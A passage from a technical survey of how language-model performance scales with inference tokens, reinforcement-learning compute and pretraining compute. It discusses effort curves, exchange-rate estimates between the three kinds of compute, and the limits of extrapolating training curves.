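| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
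| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues say both software benchmarks leave little room for improvement beyond the usual budgets. For TerminalBench, this is mainly because the budget grew by only 37%. The gain per tenfold increase in budget was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the test used 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. The two oldest models levelled off earlier on FrontierMath than the newer ones.

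Part of the growth in these curves comes from repeated attempts, which raise coverage (the share of problems that at least one attempt solves), rather than from longer thinking. A run counts as successful once any submission is right, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one, so the curves cannot fall. In effect, a perfect checker picks the best submission, even in runs where the model received no feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 points when it was not.

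In cybersecurity, where an agent can test whether an exploit works, gains continue at larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in one suite were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14.

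AISI suggests that the average curve rises smoothly because each larger budget lets the model solve more of the tasks. If the tokens needed per task were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 100 million, each tenfold increase in budget would add 25 points. The score would follow a straight line on that scale, even though each task goes abruptly from unsolved to solved. As with repeated attempts, the shape of the curve depends on the mix of tasks. If every task in a benchmark needed about a million tokens, the same model's score would jump suddenly around that budget.

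Longer tasks need more tokens. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI fitted a power law between task length and tokens needed, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These suggest a steeper relation, so the exponent warrants some caution. Redwood Research argues in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that models may use more tokens than they did a year ago because they complete larger tasks, without using more compute relative to the cost of a person doing the same task.

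A single score at a fixed budget does not show how performance changes with spending. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, recommends reporting the marginal return to spending when scores have not levelled off. For a log-linear curve, this is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in spending. For a power law, it is the elasticity, the percentage change in the score for each 1% of extra spending.

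### Larger problems and longer answers

Effort curves hold the problems fixed and vary the budget. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) instead let models reason at any length up to 75,000 tokens and increased the problem size, n. They used five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. The tasks were adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets match, deciding whether a string of n binary digits has an odd number of ones, and looking up an item in a list of n.

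Success fell roughly exponentially with problem size:

P(n) = P∞ + (P0 − P∞) · e^(−n/ν)

P0 is the success rate for the smallest problems and P∞ the rate for very large ones, which can be well above zero on a yes-or-no task because of guessing. The scale ν sets how quickly success declines as problems get larger, and Laber and colleagues use it to measure capability. For addition, ν rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest.

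Accuracy would fall exponentially with the number of steps if a model had the same small chance of an error at each step and never corrected itself. Under this assumption, the smallest model makes an error on about 3.8% of the numbers it adds, and the largest on about 0.3%.

The value of ν grew as the 0.69th power of the parameter count (plausible range 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling a model's size let it handle problems about 1.6 times as large. The exponent was also between zero and one on the other tasks.

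The length of correct answers followed a power law in n. For list look-ups the exponent was 0.52 to 0.57, so a list twice as long took 43% to 48% more tokens. Laber and colleagues found no strong evidence that larger models needed fewer tokens. Since compute per token grows with the number of parameters, the 70-billion-parameter model used about 47 times as much compute as the smallest model for an answer of the same length.

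Whether the large model is worth its extra compute depends on the problem. If success in addition starts at 100% and falls towards zero, the fitted scales imply that the small model adds 100 numbers correctly 2.3% of the time and the large one 76% of the time, a ratio of 33. If checking answers took no compute and both models' answers were the same length, repeated attempts by the small model would use slightly less compute per correct sum than the large model. At 200 numbers the ratio is about 1,100, and the large model would use far less compute.

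The study provides little evidence about newer models. It tested five models from one family, built on two base architectures, on tasks that a short program solves instantly. Some 2026 models behave differently as problems get harder. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logical deductions of increasing depth. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only modestly more tokens as depth increased, staying below 20,000 at every depth. Qwen3.5 wrote more and more as depth increased, but its derivations did not necessarily improve.

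### When more thinking lowers the score

Models write longer answers to hard problems, so the fact that long answers are often wrong doesn't by itself show that more thinking lowers accuracy. A fair test varies the thinking budget on the same problems.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy can fall when models use more computation. McFadyen and colleagues capped reasoning at 16,000 tokens per model call because Humanity's Last Exam had reported that accuracy peaks at that budget. They also rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks and most of all on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the scores didn't change. Laber and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which accuracy on mathematics and logic problems peaked at an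 intermediate length of reasoning.

In Ruiloba Portilla's charts, the leading models' scores fall beyond a certain number of tokens, and in most half-year periods the model that used the most tokens did not score highest. This evidence is weaker because it compares different models, and a model that uses many tokens may be worse for other reasons.

A simple calculation shows how extra thinking can help on some questions and hurt on others. Suppose each further round of thinking corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s. After many rounds, the share of right answers approaches r/(r + s), whatever it was at the start. If r is 3% and s is 2%, that share is 60%, so accuracy rises on questions the model at first answers correctly 40% of the time and falls on those it at first answers correctly 80% of the time. If the model can run a reliable test of its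 answers, s falls close to zero, which fits the finding that long runs help most in programming and cybersecurity.

### Several agents on one task

Adding agents may make the work faster without improving the results. Raschka expected GPT-5.6's Ultra mode, which uses four subagents, to score about the same as the Max setting, because Ultra applies a similar effort and mainly shortens the wait. No benchmark scores for Ultra were available when he wrote. The time saved depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel. If a fifth of a task has to happen in sequence, four agents cut the time to 40% at best, and no number of agents can cut it below 20%.

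Four agents usually use more tokens than one, which makes it harder to attribute their higher scores to cooperation. McFadyen and colleagues kept the total budget fixed and compared one long run with several shorter ones that shared nothing. Splitting the budget worked best on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model answers from its own knowledge. It worked worst on tasks where a run builds up files and intermediate results, because each new run starts without them. Agents that pass on partial results could avoid this loss.

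Models can also use more computation to build on their earlier results, but the gains vary widely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that, across four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using about four times as many tokens this way raised average success from 53.9% to 58.2%. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 12.4 points, while the 7-billion-parameter model showed no net change. A wrong intermediate result can also cause errors in all the reasoning built on it, a risk that independent attempts avoid.

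### Gains beyond the lengths used in training

Developers limit the length of each attempt during RL, so it is unclear whether a model can make good use of more compute than it had in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) separates gains up to the training limit from gains beyond it, and calls the gains beyond it compute extrapolation. For example, a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens per task shows no compute extrapolation if its score stops rising at 100,000 tokens, and a great deal if its score is still rising at a million.

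A few unusually long training tasks would distort this comparison, so Tillman sets the limit N such that 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. He then proposes measuring a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted from the curve below N. Suppose a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 10 points per tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, it would score 70% at 100 times N. If it scores 60% instead, it has made half of the predicted gain, and the slope is 0.5.

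Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not go beyond their training lengths in this way, and that companies began to master it only in the year before his essay, perhaps only in some domains. AISI's results fit this account, since newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. The institute cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software and made progress that earlier models could not.

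None of this shows that models keep improving beyond the amount of compute they used per task in training, because the companies don't publish that amount. A model that improves up to 50 million tokens may have trained on tasks of that size. Tillman acknowledges that outsiders mostly can't tell the difference. The summaries used in long runs make it even harder to tell. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, a run of 10 million tokens consisted of many calls with at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning each. Every call could be well within the lengths used in training, even if no training task took 10 million tokens in total.

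Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can recognise small steps forward. Scores keep rising on AISI's cybersecurity tasks but stop rising almost at once on HealthBench, which is consistent with this. But tasks with checkable progress are also the easiest to use for RL, so companies have probably trained longest on them, and the same contrast could appear without any extrapolation. Researchers could test this directly on an open model with published training lengths, if they scored its final answers and gave it no outside help in choosing among them.

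## How does reinforcement learning compute compare with pretraining and inference compute?

In the few charts that OpenAI has published, multiplying RL compute by a given factor raised scores only about half as much as multiplying inference compute by the same factor. Comparing RL with pretraining takes more guesswork, but by the best-known estimate, RL trails pretraining by more than it trails inference. Developers still got large gains from RL in 2024 and 2025 because they had previously used so little compute on it that they could multiply the amount many times without adding much to total training compute. Some models now use too much RL compute for this to be possible.

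### The o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), the post that announced o1, plots the model's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against RL compute and, separately, against test-time compute. In both plots, accuracy rises in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis that has no numbers.

In April 2025, OpenAI showed a similar chart in its launch video for o3. The score on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% as compute increases a thousandfold for o1 and a further tenfold for o3. The presenters did not say what kind of compute the axis measured. Epoch AI's analysis *How far can reasoning models scale?* concludes that it was most likely RL compute. The first version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

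### From slopes to exchange rates

In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford used these charts to estimate exchange rates between the kinds of compute. The paper version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published the following month, includes a copy of the o1 plots with relative compute marked on the axes, which confirms that each plot covers almost exactly a hundredfold range. Ord read the scores below from the charts, and the last column follows from the others.

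| Chart | Increase in compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL compute | 100 times | 33% → 66% | 16.5 |
| o1, inference compute | 100 times | 20% → 80% | 30 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000 times | 26% → 88% | 15.5 |

The RL lines are about half as steep as the inference lines, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of RL compute. Raising performance from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. Increasing RL compute tenfold improves performance as much as increasing inference compute by a factor of about three (the square root of ten).

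Ord checked this rate against charts that plot scores against the number of tokens used. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times o1's RL compute, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rate predicts. GPT-5 also matched o3's scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond with about a third of the tokens. This would fit the rate if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison does not test the rate.

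Ord notes that each new model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. He cites estimates by Jones (2021) and by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that using 1,000 times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using 100 times as much training compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, matching one of these GPT jumps would take a million times as much RL compute.

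This is the weakest part of the argument. Jones studied board games, and both estimates are older than o1. Errors also grow quickly because the calculation doubles an exponent. If 100 times the training compute were equivalent to only 100 times the inference compute, the answer would be 10,000 instead of a million. AIME also covers only competition mathematics, whereas each new GPT model improved at a wide range of tasks.

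### The slopes as exponents

Converting these slopes into sigmoid exponents makes them easier to compare with other RL experiments. For illustration, take a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. The odds of success then grow as a power B of compute, and

B = log(odds after / odds before) / log(factor by which compute grew)

With 100 times the RL compute, the success rate rises from 33% to 66%. The odds of success rise from 0.49 to 1.94, or 3.9 times, so B is about 0.3. The longer chart with o3 gives 0.33. For inference, the same increase in compute raises the odds sixteenfold, from 0.25 to 4, so B is 0.6. Ten times the RL compute doubles the odds of success, while ten times the inference compute quadruples them. In Tan and colleagues' runs, ten times the RL compute would multiply the odds by 1.4 to 1.6 at the end of training, so OpenAI's returns were, if anything, somewhat better than those of open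 experiments.

Khatri and colleagues' exponents of nearly 2 measure how fast one run approaches its own ceiling, with the model, problems and recipe all fixed, so they don't necessarily mean that returns to compute are far steeper. If their standard run started at a pass rate of 0.35, it gained about 16 points while compute grew fourfold in the middle of the run, then levelled off near 0.61. OpenAI's models needed ten times the compute to gain 16 points, but they kept improving as compute grew by four orders of magnitude. OpenAI's trend line could be made up of a series of steep runs with ever better recipes, as Microsoft AI's may be. The exponent also depends on the assumed ceiling, and for o1's RL it would be 0.41 with a ceiling of 0.8 instead of 1.

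### What a tenfold increase costs

The cost of scaling RL depends on how much a developer already spends on it. Let r be RL compute divided by pretraining compute. If the other stages are negligible, ten times the RL compute multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute after ten times the RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
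| 3.75% | 1.33 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 300% | 7.75 times |

Ord uses o1 and o3 to show that scaling RL adds little to total training compute when RL starts as a small share of it. If RL used 1% as much compute as o1's pretraining, the tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Having o1 think three times as long would have produced the same gain, but tripled the inference compute for every answer.

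Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord estimated that by November 2025 companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by about half a million, which he rounds up to a million. For xAI's Grok 4, trained on 200,000 GPUs, a millionfold increase in the total would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity production. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which scaling RL further would require large increases in total training compute.

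The increases would also come more slowly. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that overall training compute grows about fourfold a year, and RL compute cannot grow faster than that for long once it makes up much of the total. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

A large increase in RL compute can be worth its cost if the model is used enough. At Ord's rates, a developer can get the same gain from ten times the RL compute or three times the inference compute. If the original RL cost r times as much as pretraining, the extra RL adds a one-time cost of 9r times the pretraining cost. Tripling inference compute adds twice the current cost of serving the model. More RL is therefore cheaper if serving the model over its lifetime would otherwise cost more than 4.5r times as much as pretraining. That threshold is 4.5% of the pretraining cost when RL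 costs 1% as much as pretraining, and 4.5 times the pretraining cost when the two cost the same. A very widely used model could pass even the higher threshold. However, the calculation is biased toward RL because it assumes that further RL would not make the model's answers longer.

Ord's rates also imply how best to divide a training budget between pretraining and RL. If 100 times the pretraining compute improves performance as much as a million times the RL compute, each tenfold increase in pretraining is worth three tenfold increases in RL. If the gains add, performance grows as 3·log P + log R, where P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute. An extra unit of compute then brings a gain proportional to 3/P in pretraining and 1/R in RL. The best split makes these gains equal, so P = 3R and RL would get a quarter of the budget, whatever its size.

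Shen and colleagues' chess experiments gave a similar share, 20% to 28%, though the agreement could be a coincidence. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but the best share for RL rises and then falls as the total budget grows. A poor exchange rate is therefore a reason for a developer who pays for both stages not to let RL grow far beyond pretraining, but it doesn't justify neglecting RL.

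### How much training compute goes to RL

Published figures for RL compute range from less than 0.01% of pretraining compute to several times as much, and they do not all count the same things. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Epoch AI gives about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, which started from the same pretrained model, but bases this on a very uncertain outside estimate that RL generated 2 trillion tokens and cost roughly $1 million. DeepSeek's V3.2 report puts all of post-training at more than 10% of the pretraining cost.

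A model can perform well even when its RL training uses little compute relative to pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that RL used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose benchmark scores were comparable to those of o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and less than 0.01% as much for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But the developers had first fine-tuned both models on reasoning traces from other reasoning models, so much of what they would otherwise have had to learn through RL came from RL that another company had already done.

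xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 showed a chart in which the bar for RL compute was about as tall as the bar for pretraining. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company said it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3. Interconnects warns against treating the chart as precise, because its vertical axis has no labels. The comparison also depends on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOPs. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that processors reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, RL that took as many GPU-hours as pretraining would use only half as many FLOPs.

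The largest shares come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled RL 20 times further on the pretrained model behind Composer 1, using more compute for post-training than had been used to pretrain the model. A Cursor vice president said about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute went into the pretrained base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic that puts Cursor's own training at about 85% of the total compute.

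That 85% includes more than RL, because Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes further pretraining. Cursor built both Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot had already pretrained. A company that gets its base model from someone else can spend nearly all its compute on later stages, so these shares do not show the best split for a company that pretrains its own base model.

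*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open model whose developers ran every stage of training themselves. Pretraining took most of the GPU-hours. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings. According to the report, developers have to experiment more in post-training, and especially in RL, because the theory is less developed. Estimates of RL's share of compute that count only the final run leave out these experiments.

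### How far to trust the slopes

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord and agrees that extra inference often seems to use compute more efficiently than extra RL when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer. But it treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on axes without numbers, and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see.

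Ord's November paper includes a labelled copy of the o1 plots, which resolves the complaint about the axes. The shortage of data is harder to fix. All the RL curves come from one company and one mathematics competition, and OpenAI published no repeated runs from which to estimate how much the slope varies by chance.

Epoch AI also argues that better algorithms can make the curve steeper. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much smaller scales than o1 and o3. Part of that difference may come from the instability of the GRPO run. Still, if OpenAI's RL slope doubled, it would match the slope for inference. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the RL compute instead of 10,000, and a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 times instead of a million. Such an improvement since o3 is plausible because, as Epoch AI points out, RL used so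 little compute in the days of o1 that OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient.

The reply also disputes how long high inference costs last. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third. But anyone who wants the newest abilities still pays the initial price.

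### A rough check against pretraining

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 allow RL to be compared with pretraining without using inference as an intermediate step. The two companies' chief scientists published their models' pretraining losses in a discussion about pacing AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) argues that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) replies that pretraining loss does not depend on RL, so it misses part of what makes a model capable.

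oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, which pair each model's pretraining loss with a score on a capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower loss, gained only 10 points over GPT-4o. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), another essay by Ord, describes GPT-4.5 as a tenfold increase in pretraining over GPT-4. The step from o1 to o3, which used ten times the RL compute, added 6.5 points. If the 10-point gain also reflects a tenfold increase in pretraining, ten times the RL compute raised the index about two thirds as much as ten times the pretraining,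 whereas Ord's rates imply a third.

The comparison is crude. GPT-4o and GPT-4 are different models, and OpenAI changed more than compute between the models compared here. The scores for o1 and o3 also presumably include the benefit of long reasoning, so some of the apparent gain from RL comes from inference compute. Even so, the figures suggest that the millionfold estimate may be much too high.

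Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which would leave RL and inference as the main ways to use more compute, but pretraining progress sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Progress in training therefore no longer depends on RL alone. They plot loss against time, not compute, so the trend does not show whether the return on each unit of pretraining compute improved.

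### Sparse feedback and the shape of the curve

In work published by Oxford AIGI, Ord also estimates how many bits of information a model can learn from each unit of computation. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model well into pretraining can already predict most of the text, so each new token supplies only about 3 bits.

In RL with a right-or-wrong check, each attempt supplies at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 10%, it supplies 0.47 bits. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, about one thirty-thousandth of the pretraining figure. For agents that use a million tokens before getting a result, the ratio falls to about one three-millionth.

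These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord lists several reasons why they may matter less than they seem to. Partial credit can supply more than one bit, and a bit about whether a solution worked is likely to be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment. He suggests that the main effect of the shortage may be that RL makes models very good at the tasks they practise but adds little elsewhere.

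A commenter on Ord's scaling essay objected that sparse feedback, however severe, does not by itself explain a shallower slope. Suppose the score grows with the logarithm of the information received, and each unit of RL compute C supplies a small fixed amount ε. Then

log(ε·C) = log ε + log C

The inefficiency shifts the line to the right, but each tenfold increase in compute still adds the same number of points. The slope falls only if ε shrinks as training goes on.

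Ord accepted this and, in his replies, proposed a reason why ε would shrink. In DeepSeek's published training curve, the average answer grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If each step takes compute proportional to the number of steps already completed, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of steps, its slope against compute is half what it would be if answer length stayed constant. More generally, if answer length grows as the kth power of the number of steps, the slope is divided by k + 1.

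That would explain a twofold disadvantage relative to pretraining, but not the threefold one in Ord's rates. The commenter guessed that RL compute must grow by 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude to match each order of magnitude of pretraining compute, so a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute. If the explanation is right, developers might reduce the disadvantage by limiting how fast answers lengthen, as Meta did by penalising long reasoning.

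### What longer thinking cannot replace

Other commenters objected that an exchange rate leaves out the main reason to do RL, which is to raise the level at which longer thinking stops helping. If a model's score levels off at 50% however long it thinks, no amount of inference compute can replace the RL that would take it to 70%. One of them asked whether the purely pretrained version of Grok 4, given 100 times the inference compute, would match a finished model that had received 10,000 times as much RL. Ord's rates come from ranges where both curves were still rising, and the inference curve for o1 comes from a model that RL had already trained to reason at length.

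Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, and he thought most of its benefit came from this. He had compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet that he took to be its base. On a mock AIME, he attributed 4 points of the gain to better answers at the same length and 45 to the model being able to use much longer answers. On GPQA Diamond the split was more even, at 9 and 15 points. If most of the gain from RL depends on longer answers, the developer pays for RL training once but pays for the extra length every time the model answers.

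Finally, Ord and his critic disagreed about whether customers will cover that cost. Many consumers pay about a dollar a day for AI, and Ord argued that few could pay a thousand dollars a day for a GPT-sized improvement achieved through inference. His critic replied that models able to complete longer and harder tasks would be worth much more to users, and that their price should be compared with the cost of hiring a person to do the same work.

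## How far can post-training curves be extrapolated?

Two sigmoid curves with very different ceilings can fit the early scores from an RL run about equally well. For example, both curves could start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have an exponent B of 1, but one could have a ceiling of 0.70 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 0.90 and a midpoint of 20,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 0.70 | Ceiling of 0.90 | Difference in points |
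|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.336 | 0.329 | 0.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.392 | 0.378 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.567 | 0.600 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.664 | 0.800 | 13.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.696 | 0.888 | 19.2 |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, the run has made either half or a third of its eventual gain, and it is hard to tell which from the scores so far because the two curves differ by at most 1.5 points up to then. In practice they would be even harder to separate, because the exponent B is also unknown. Raising B from 1 to 1.11 on the lower curve brings it within 0.7 points of the higher one over the first 10,000 GPU-hours, but still leaves a gap of 19 points at a million. Sampling alone gives each checkpoint a standard error of up to 0.4 points when a pass rate averages 16,000 answers, as in the evaluations of Khatri and colleagues, and chance differences between training runs add to that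 error.

Real fits can go wrong in the same way. Cheng and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the LiveCodeBench coding scores of their mathematics-only run. The best fit had a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, although the data ended at roughly 4,200. Taken literally, this fit implies that with enough mathematics training the model would solve every problem in the benchmark. With compute measured in training steps instead of GPU-hours, the midpoint was about 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the fitted run, and the researchers warn that the data barely constrain this estimate.

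### How far the tests reach

Most public tests of RL curves for language models extend to two or three times the compute used to fit the curve. OpenAI's 2023 forecast of GPT-4's pretraining loss extrapolated much further.

| Quantity predicted | Compute relative to the end of the fit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter model after RL | 2 times | Close to the forecast |
| Pass rate of Llama 4 Scout after RL | 2.8 times | Close to the forecast |
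| Benchmark scores of a 14-billion-parameter model after RL | Nearly 2 times | Reliable for mathematics, less so for coding and planning |
| Ratings of RL agents in two video games | 100 times | About 80 Elo points too high |
| GPT-4's pretraining loss | Up to 10,000 times, relative to the smaller models | Accurate |

A twofold test is weak if it starts early in the run. In the example above, the two sigmoids differ by only 3.3 points at 20,000 GPU-hours, not much more than the two-point margin that Khatri and colleagues use for comparing ceilings. A test that starts late is also weak, because the curve has already nearly flattened.

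The games result, from October 2026, is a much longer extrapolation. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, the Google DeepMind team fitted a line to agents trained with 10^15 to 10^17 operations, then trained new ones with 10^18 and 10^19. The forecasts were respectable even at 10^19, a hundred times the most compute used in the fit. The Starpilot agent was rated 1,312 against a forecast of 1,393, and the Craftax agent 2,186 against 2,267. The lines rise by 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase in compute, so both agents were about as strong as the lines predicted for a little under half their compute.

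It may also contain an early sign of flattening. With the settings the fitted laws recommended, the Craftax agent gained only 123 points from the last tenfold increase, a little over half of what the line implies. However, the team did not search for the best model size at that budget, so a poor choice of size could explain part of the shortfall.

Two features of the study make its success hard to transfer to reasoning models. First, the team trained new agents for each compute budget, with ten repeats, and matched model size, batch size and learning rate to the budget. This is much more like a pretraining study than like following one language model through one run. Second, the forecasts depended heavily on the choice of measure. They were much worse when the team fitted average points per game instead of Elo, and in Craftax the line did not match even the data used to fit it.

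However, Elo measures how often one agent beats others in the same group, so even an accurate forecast of it isn't enough to predict what the agent will be able to do in the game. This matters to someone planning to use an AI model for software work, who wants to know how many tasks it will finish. The team doubts that a single law holds across all RL environments, because progress depends on how each environment's rewards and rules interact.

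### Changes of recipe

When a developer changes the model, the problems or the recipe during a long project, the old curve no longer applies and can overestimate or underestimate performance.

Nobody has a dependable list of which changes raise the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* attributes ceilings to the data, checker quality, model architecture and context length. It treats the loss function and numerical precision as mainly affecting speed. However, changes to both seemed to raise the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' short runs, but the effect largely disappeared in the full recipe.

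Published model scores give some idea of how much recipes drift over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 7,000 model checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. They estimated the score that only a small, fixed share of models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute, and modeled this boundary as a sigmoid. They fitted the boundary on older models and checked it on newer ones. On four of the six tasks, the share of newer models below the boundary was less than two percentage points from the expected share.

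In mathematics, the boundary kept moving up. Better post-training is a likely reason, since developers have used RL with checkable answers most heavily there, but the study relates scores to pretraining compute and cannot separate the effect of RL from other improvements. The result suggests that a ceiling estimated from older models soon goes out of date in mathematics, which is also the subject with the best-documented RL curves.

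### Running out of useful problems

Extrapolating a curve to more compute assumes that there are enough problems to train on. Khatri and colleagues' longest run generated about 15 million answers from roughly 52,000 problems. At 16 answers per problem on each pass, that is about 18 passes through the set, ignoring the easy problems that the recipe drops. A run ten times as long on the same set would make about 180 passes, well past the 100 repetitions at which Tan and colleagues' model overfitted. A tenfold extrapolation would therefore go beyond the tested range of data repetition as well as compute.

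Problems also become less useful for training as the model improves. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, 19% of groups of 16 attempts contain only right answers and so provide no training signal. At 99%, the share is 85%, and the model has to generate nearly seven groups on average to get one that provides any signal. Dropping such problems saves compute but shrinks the training set.

Epoch AI warned in May 2025 that developers might struggle to find, write or generate enough varied and difficult problems. One response is to make existing tasks harder. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (Jing, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) automatically transformed the environments of 294 agent tasks while keeping each task's goal and completion requirements. Success rates fell for all six models tested, by 57 to 77 percentage points on the Claw-Eval-Live benchmark.

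So there is at least no shortage of difficult tasks. But a large drop in success rate can make tasks too hard. At a success rate of 3%, 61% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. The method also keeps the goals fixed, so it adds harder versions of known tasks but few new kinds of task. If the ceiling on performance depends on task variety, harder tasks may only delay the plateau.

Models can also write their own practice problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) pairs each theorem the model is trying to prove with a synthetic problem, which is suitable for training in some rounds but not in others. The horizontal axis of the scaling curve should include the compute spent on producing and filtering such problems, because leaving it out would make the returns look better than they are.

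### Saturated benchmarks and open-ended work

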